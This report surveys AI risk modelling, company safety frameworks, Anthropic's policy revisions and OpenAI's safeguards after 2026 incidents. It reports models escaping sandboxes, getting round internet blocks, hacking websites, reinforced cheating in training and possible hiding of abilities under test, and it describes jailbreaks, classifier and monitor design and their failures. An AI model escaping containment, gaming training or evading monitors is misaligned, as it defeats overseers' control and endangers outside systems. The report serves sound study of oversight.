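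The models estimate that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it in the other two, espionage by top states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages, so the decrease may be partly an artefact of the method.

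Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact figures for decisions. They have more confidence in comparisons, such as which attack steps AI makes easier. These comparisons could help defenders decide what to protect first.

The risk models leave out safeguards, which is their most important omission for the method of Campos and colleagues. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI, either by bypassing its safeguards or by altering a model with public parameters. The risk models therefore connect the KRI to harm but do not include the KCI, so a developer could not use them to work out how strong its safeguards need to be. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access as a factor. The risk models also hold victims' defences constant, although defenders can use AI too.

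The inputs to the risk models go out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the systems used to represent the best AI, had already roughly reached the fictional rule's 60% Cybench score. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Two later AI models beat that trend. Once models solve every task in a benchmark, the benchmark can no longer show how much more dangerous the next model is.

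Experiments that compare people's success with and without AI would be better evidence than benchmark scores. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, carried out at the research institute RAND. But such experiments are expensive, they cannot test future models, and nobody can realistically recruit a state's best hackers to attack a defence contractor.

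SaferAI is now applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biosecurity experts have no comparable record and must reason about attacks that have never happened. The ranges are therefore likely to be even wider.

### How companies' frameworks compare

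SaferAI also used the framework to assess what companies had published. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* turned the framework into 65 weighted criteria and scored 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

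Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score an imaginary company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Range of scores | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7–32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5–28% | 17% | 39% |
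| Treating risks | 5–41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 7–49% | 20% | 75% |

Analysis and evaluation, which includes tolerances and paired thresholds, has the lowest ceiling. Every company scored below 25% on defining a tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company could not fix this by copying its competitors, because none of them had done it well. Governance has a high ceiling because some companies had made detailed commitments that others could adopt, although most scored zero on having a dedicated risk executive and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

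None of the companies scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do and offered few safeguards.

These scores measure how closely a document matches SaferAI's own framework, which is more demanding than anything the industry had agreed to. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for all 780 scores.

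A good score doesn't show that a company keeps its promises. xAI committed to sharing its test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports them. The criteria also don't cover whether a threshold is set at the right level, so a company could score well with one that is far too high. The ranking depends on what the assessor counts. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The scores also describe policies at one moment, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had assessed.

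The generally low scores are more reliable than the ranking. Assessors might reasonably disagree about whether a company deserves 25% or 50% on a criterion, so the one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. Disagreements would have to be much larger to turn a median of 18% into a good result.

### False precision

The obvious objection to this approach is that its numbers look more reliable than they are. A company could announce a yearly risk of 0.9%, just under a tolerance of 1%, even though a reasonable change to one input would raise it to 9%. Managers and regulators might trust the figure because it came from a calculation, and a company could adjust the inputs until the result met the tolerance.

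Campos and colleagues reply that developers who do not state a risk tolerance still set one through their choice of safeguards. The company that released the stronger model with 95% safeguards accepted a 4.9% yearly risk, even if nobody there calculated it. Leaving the number out makes it harder for outsiders to object, or to notice if the company accepts more risk the following year.

This is a good defense of the tolerance. A tolerance is a decision about how much harm is acceptable, so a company can state one exactly without claiming to know anything about the world. The objection has more force against the risk estimate that the company compares with the tolerance, because that estimate is a claim about the world and may be badly wrong.

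Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) defend rough estimates in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* by arguing that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage hardly changes, the model needs fixing, but almost no result could disprove a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". This advantage depends on someone comparing predictions with outcomes, and SaferAI acknowledges in its post that it has not yet tested its models against real incidents.

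SaferAI's main precedent is the first large probabilistic study of nuclear reactor safety, published in 1975. One adviser had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about. Critics attacked the results, and the US nuclear regulator partly rejected them in 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island that year developed from such minor events. The regulator later set a limit on the chance of reactor core damage of less than one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

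The nuclear precedent shows that a risk model can be useful before its overall risk estimates are reliable. It is weaker evidence that these estimates will become reliable for AI, because reactors, unlike AI systems, have parts whose failures engineers can count.

Fabien, a commenter on the SaferAI post, thought experts would probably give better answers if researchers asked them directly how much damage to expect, because breaking the question into small pieces can leave out whatever matters most. For example, attacks might multiply once they become profitable, or victims might improve their defences as losses mount. He also argued that if experts agree on the pieces but not on the total, they disagree with the model, and the calculation hides that disagreement.

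SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that some older research supports breaking estimates down. Experts who answer a broad question may each be imagining a different attack, and a single total doesn't show which step to defend. But SaferAI agreed that its models don't capture changes in behaviour well, and said their static nature was probably their biggest drawback. It said it would like to use both methods and compare them, but had lacked the time and money.

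*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, comes closer to the direct method. Respondents considered a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite hacking tools. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm, a program that spreads by itself, would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. These estimates are also very uncertain, and the respondents disagreed about which safeguards would help most. Asking directly avoids the assumptions of SaferAI's models but gives engineers less information to work with.

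Even a wide range of estimates can be enough to make some decisions. Suppose a regulator wanted to limit the yearly damage from ransomware attacks on small businesses. The simulated experts' range for late 2025 runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. If the limit were $5 million, the whole range would be above it, and society would need stronger protection even if the estimates were rough. The range would be entirely below a limit of $3 billion. But if the limit were $500 million, which is inside the range, the model could not show whether the damage exceeded it.

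A tolerance therefore needs a rule about confidence as well as a number. The most likely value, $103 million, is below the $500 million limit, but the 95th percentile is above it. Campos and colleagues ask developers to estimate the upper bound of a model's capabilities, which is a cautious choice for one input, but they do not specify how sure a developer must be that the total risk is below its tolerance. Without such a rule, two companies with the same tolerance and evidence could reach opposite decisions about whether to halt.

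## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first AI company to publish a frontier safety framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 linked a model's abilities to the safeguards it needed, an approach SaferAI also proposed later. But Anthropic described its capability thresholds in words and did not calculate them from a risk tolerance. It has revised the policy eight times since, and in February 2026 it dropped the central promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

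### If-then commitments and safety levels

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that it wrote the original policy for dangers that did not exist yet but could appear quickly. The policy relied on if-then commitments. For instance, if a model knew enough biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model.

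Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on biosafety levels, the US standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Staff working with harmless bacteria need little more than a sink and a clean bench, while those working with Ebola need sealed suits with their own air supply.

| Level in 2023 | Models it covered |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Models with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
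| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, but no more practical help than a search engine |
| ASL-3 | Models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or have some ability to act on their own |
| ASL-4 and above | Left for later |

The comparison with laboratories is imperfect because a laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling before work starts, while an AI developer has to test a model to find out which level it needs. The tests may not give a clear answer.

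Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It hoped that the commitment would push its staff to build safeguards in time and that competitors would copy the policy. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

After a year, Anthropic reported on its policy page that it had breached the policy in some small ways. Staff had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The second lapse matters more, because a model can look safely below a threshold if testers don't draw out its full abilities.

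Version 2.0, from October 2024, allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three. It also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under this version, the stronger safeguards applied if staff could not show that a model was safe, even if they had not shown that it was dangerous.

### Activating level 3

Anthropic followed this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them.

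Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use the model scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Each figure had a margin of error of around 13 percentage points. The trial also tested only written plans, and writing a good plan is much easier than producing a weapon.

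Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. It could relax the safeguards later if better evidence showed they were unnecessary, but it could not undo help the model had already given.

Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests cannot show that the risk is low, but passing them is not enough to show that it is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

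Anthropic's 2024 plans had four layers of safeguards against misuse. The company would vet customers who needed exemptions, filter requests and answers in real time, analyse conversations more slowly afterwards, and respond quickly to newly discovered jailbreaks. The filters, called classifiers, are separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous material.

Other safeguards protect the model's parameters from theft. Staff need a colleague's approval to access the parameters, and company computers run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to create fake copies of the parameters that would trigger an alarm if anyone accessed them.

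One of the simplest measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's parameters take up two terabytes. A thief with a connection of ten gigabits per second could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the company capped outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The cap has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out, or the thief could use several at once.

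Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of the policy, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came mostly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. That argument is reasonable, but changing a standard just before having to meet it gives outsiders a reason to doubt the standard.

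### Testing the filters

Anthropic had published tests of the filters in January 2025, in the paper *Constitutional Classifiers*. The researchers generated training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, appeared in January 2026.

| | 2025 original | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without filters | People found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours of attacks |
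| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The two sets of attacks are too different to show how much protection improved. The gains in cost and convenience are clearer. Out of a million harmless requests, the original would have wrongly refused about 3,800 and the successor about 500.

The successor uses less compute because a very small classifier screens conversations using the model's internal activity, and only suspicious ones go to a larger classifier. The larger classifier evaluates the request and the answer together. The original used separate filters for each, so it could miss an exchange in which neither looked dangerous alone.

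Making a weapon requires answers to many questions, so Anthropic concentrates on "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly all of them. If one success were enough, a safeguard that let 4.4% of attacks succeed would be poor protection, since an attacker can keep trying.

In the 2025 work, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version and found no universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic then opened a more practical version to the public for a week, and one of the 339 participants found a universal jailbreak.

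Anthropic later automated its search for jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a goal of finding them at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. The company compared an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September 2026 and declared the goal complete in October, having set the test and judged the result itself.

None of these tests would have found the most serious known failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run for anyone who reached the models through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors had vetted them, often without screening that could have stopped a malicious applicant.

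A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters' blocking and the record of what they would have blocked. Because the two safeguards had this common cause of failure, the record could not alert anyone that blocking was off. A hazard analysis of the kind Mylius carried out looks for this sort of missing feedback.

Anthropic later ran another model over every message people had sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the others came from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says it is now more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about.

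### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

By early 2026, Anthropic thought that it had shown ASL-3 to be feasible but that the next levels might not be. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained the change in a blog post. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, who both work with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), discusses Karnofsky's reasons and Anthropic's.

The main argument is that if Anthropic paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument also depends on Anthropic using its leading position better than whoever replaced it would, which outsiders cannot easily check. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but point out that a pause would have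 been a credible warning and might have moved governments to act.

Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Version 3.0 reduces the incentive to avoid such a declaration by attaching fewer consequences to it, but this also makes the declaration less useful to everyone else. The company still decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold.

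Karnofsky stressed how much work ASL-3 had taken and said that even higher security standards were not currently possible. RAND says the same of SL5, the highest of its five security levels, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. This doesn't explain the whole change, because Version 3.0 also moved SL4, a lower standard, from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

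Finally, Karnofsky thought that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund reply that a company that considers regulation the only solution should campaign harder for it. Anthropic's chief executive has since campaigned more for regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation that includes audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

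### What version 3 asks of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets out the company's own plans beside what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| If AI systems can... | Anthropic plans to... | It recommends that every frontier developer... |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
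| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend safeguards of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on warning signs | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near SL4 |
| Sabotage the sensitive work that people trust them with | Publish what it knows about its systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
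| Automate research, or dramatically speed it up | Keep and analyse complete records of AI development, and improve its security, red teaming and alignment tests | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the AI systems |

A "strong argument" is close to a safety case. Anthropic dropped the lists of controls for future levels because it found them too rigid. This lets engineers use safeguards not yet invented, but it gives an auditor less to check. Anthropic concedes that developers' ideas of a good argument may differ greatly, and would like third parties to judge the arguments.

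The policy still includes some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make the argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a single serious competitor is close behind and careless, the case that most worries Anthropic.

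The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. In February 2026 these included starting unconventional security research and centralising records of all critical AI development so that AI could search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments, but says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. By April it had started the security research and replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

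Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. For each threat, the company presents its evidence, describes its safeguards and judges the risk that remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk and report where its practice departed from what it described in the previous report.

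The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. If they want to proceed partly because other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve.

Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers, who have no financial interest in the company, then see a nearly complete version and publish their comments. Since version 3.2, the trust can also request a review at any time.

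The other revisions mostly changed definitions. Version 3.1 confirmed that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new weapons, and version 3.4 rewrote the one for automated research. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

### From evidence to a risk level

The first of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, rated the risk from automated research as very low, the risks from sabotage and known types of weapon as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new types of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic has since corrected its February rating for biological risk from very low to low, because its assessment had not considered the human feedback platforms.

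Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August builds a more formal argument about misalignment from eight claims. Misalignment here means behaviour that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The report sorts it into three kinds: what Anthropic already knows about, what it may have missed that appears across a wide range of situations, and what it may have missed because it appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

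Anthropic then argues that these quantities are small. The blogger thezvi went through the claims one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report* and accepted several, but raised objections to the evidence.

| Anthropic's claim | Its support | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| Models probably cannot do much in secret | In tests, they are bad at hiding their reasoning and disguising their actions | A model that recognises a test might hide these abilities |
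| Severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, and assessments that look for it | The assessments are weakest if the model is dangerous and knows that it is being tested |
| Misalignment limited to particular situations would do little expected harm | Mostly past experience | The particular situation could be one where the model is sure nobody is testing it |
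| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | A model would have to plan at length, and monitors would catch it at least once | Anthropic failed to notice unintended internet access in its own evaluations until it looked back |
| The analysis covers the threats that matter | Eight pathways, such as poisoning the training data of later models | Ruling out eight known pathways does not rule out unexpected ones |

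Reported incidents support the objection about monitoring. According to thezvi, models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only through a large review of old records, which it began after similar events at OpenAI.

The claims also depend on each other. If models can do much more in secret than Anthropic believes, the assessments become less reliable and the monitors miss more, so several of the small quantities would grow at once. Anthropic acknowledges this. Multiplying the factors together hides this dependence, which is the same problem as two filters sharing a weakness.

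Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. This was a sensible way to allow for mistakes in those arguments. Without numbers, though, nobody can tell how large the allowance was, or how close "low" is to a level the company would refuse to accept.

Anthropic also gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review the misalignment section. The model wrote that the section was candid overall, but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for removing all mention of an informative incident. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair but published the report without fully addressing them. The model was an odd choice to judge the safety of models like itself, but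 it had seen more of the evidence than any outsider.

Three reviewers from METR, an outside evaluation group, also reviewed the section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain the terms of the review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if the review had been damning, Anthropic could have blocked it, and the public might never have learned of it.

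### The dispute over broken promises

Before 2026, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Critics of version 3.0 say the company broke this promise when it became inconvenient. Anthropic's defenders can point to a footnote that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections.

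The footnote is a weak defence. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened it in the second version. Many people took the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic announced the change and gave reasons, so it did not secretly violate its policy. But people who trusted the promise because it was supposed to hold under commercial pressure have good reason to trust the next one less.

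The GovAI researchers disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied it, because they had never thought a pause likely, existing safeguards stayed in place, and the Risk Reports gave outsiders more information about internal models than any competitor provided. They concluded that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that nobody will follow.

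Williams and Freund qualified their verdict. They warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return, and noted that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They suggested easy improvements, such as a minimum level of staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain level of capability.

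The August report supports their view of transparency. Anthropic did not have to reveal the eleven months without filters, and thezvi, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, called the disclosures a moderately positive update overall. An if-then commitment, however, is supposed to limit what the company can do when it would rather carry on.

Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" capable groups. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for rare experts. In August, Anthropic said that its models might give such groups significant uplift but did not meet the new definition. The models might therefore have met the old definition.

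Anthropic replies that the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. The blogger thezvi considers that threat a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. More generally, thezvi expects AI companies to rewrite any threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way, and would rather they honoured it and accepted some downside. If Anthropic applied the old threshold until the next scheduled review, it could still correct a bad definition, and outsiders would not have to wonder whether a particular model had prompted the change.

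### The automated research threshold

The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.

Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, ordinary progress is a ninefold yearly gain from extra computing power and better methods combined. Twice that rate would be an 81-fold gain (9²), because yearly gains multiply. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

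In August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. With a ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 would mean a yearly gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell these gains apart.

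METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

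On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner defends using forecasts because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But the filing does not identify the models, the expected speed-up or the date.

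The announcement also exposed a gap in the policy. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it. In its separate plan for this threshold, the company promises outside review, the complete records and stronger security, but not a pause. Under the policy that Anthropic replaced in February, the company would have had to show how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

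On 30 November, Anthropic nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to move more slowly. A pause in general release protects the public from misuse of new models, but does much less about automated research, which takes place inside the company before release.

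## OpenAI's safeguards for training and internal use after the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of isolation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had a frontier safety framework, but much of it concerned whether to release a model. It has since added safeguards for training and internal use, and it wants its researchers to argue in writing that a training run is safe enough to continue.

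### What the Preparedness Framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from December 2023. The second version, from April 2025, tracked three main categories of risk: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An internal safety group reviewed the evidence and advised the company's leaders, who made the decision.

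OpenAI had to have safeguards in place before it deployed a model at the High level, but it needed them during development only at the Critical level. This makes sense if the main danger is misuse by customers, who have no access to a model before it is deployed, but less sense if a model can cause harm on its own while the company is still testing it.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks while announcing a companion document on its legal duties in California and Europe. The companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. OpenAI had therefore identified the type of risk involved in the incident about two months before it happened.

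### Which step failed

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public models have. Testing a model with every safeguard on could make it look less capable than it is.

This is a weakness of if-then commitments in general. A company tests a model to find out which safeguards it needs, so it doesn't have to have them in place until after the test, which is too late if the test itself is dangerous.

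OpenAI partly failed to identify the risk, as some of the people who needed a warning did not have it or did not recognise it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model because it underestimated the model's abilities. But in late May an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident over related activity, fixed some of the problems and resumed the evaluations. The leaders who handled that response did not understand the wider significance of what the agents had been doing.

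OpenAI has described this tendency in another model too. That model, built to work on long tasks, often looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. Earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

A lower threshold for safeguards during development would have helped only if OpenAI had rated the research model correctly. A rule covering every powerful model being tested would have depended less on that rating.

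OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but it still failed. The company had also left out protections that it gives its customers. In a later test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. However, OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong.

Monitoring was the clearest failure, because OpenAI could have monitored the evaluations without distorting their results. A filter that blocks hacking attempts would lower a model's score on a hacking test, but a monitor can read what the model does and alert staff if it leaves the test environment. OpenAI already monitored many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the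 models breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the ones available in July might have done worse.

There had been earlier signs in training. OpenAI reviewed a run that contributed to the research model and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common as the run went on. The run used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns high scores on the tasks it attempts, so training had reinforced some of the cheating. OpenAI could have used the rate of cheating as a key risk indicator and required staff to stop the run if the rate exceeded a set limit.

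### New monitoring and the August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the incident. The office of US Representative Ted Lieu quotes the company as saying that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown until OpenAI had the right safeguards. The framework's rule for development therefore did slow work on a model that OpenAI only suspected of crossing the threshold. Anthropic also acted before it had shown that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold.

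OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It also said it would revise the framework to cover safeguards during both training and deployment.

In OpenAI's new multi-stage monitoring, small classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token, the short unit of text a model produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any visible reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

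OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference (running a model) that it covers. The increase is smaller for a whole training run, which also uses computing to update the model's parameters. If inference took up 60% of a run's computing, for example, monitoring would add about 12% to the total. Constantin's description of monitoring as taking "a fifth of the machine" therefore overstates the increase for a training run.

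*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that an employee from each of two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the monitoring as it stood on 21 July and found several new weaknesses.

### The September pause

On 20 September, another internal research model got around a block on internet access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

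Unlike in July, the monitor worked, but the steps that should have followed its alert failed. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have stopped the run about two hours earlier.

OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its fixes and tried to break them in further tests. It would not resume training the model involved, and planned to start a new run with more work on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. This was a stronger response than repairing the block and continuing to train the same model, which might have tried another way out.

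The training suspension lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, released on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and evaluation. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that the company had barred internet access.

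Offline training goes further than the 2022 Berkeley proposal to limit a model's access to the web. It also requires more of the company, which must supply any software and information the model needs for its tasks. But removing the connection leaves less room for error than blocking certain kinds of traffic, because a block can have gaps.

### Safeguards from research to release

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages of a model's life, along with plans for responding to and disclosing incidents.

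| Stage | Main safeguards | Why the emphasis differs |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes and offline training | The model may not have finished its safety training |
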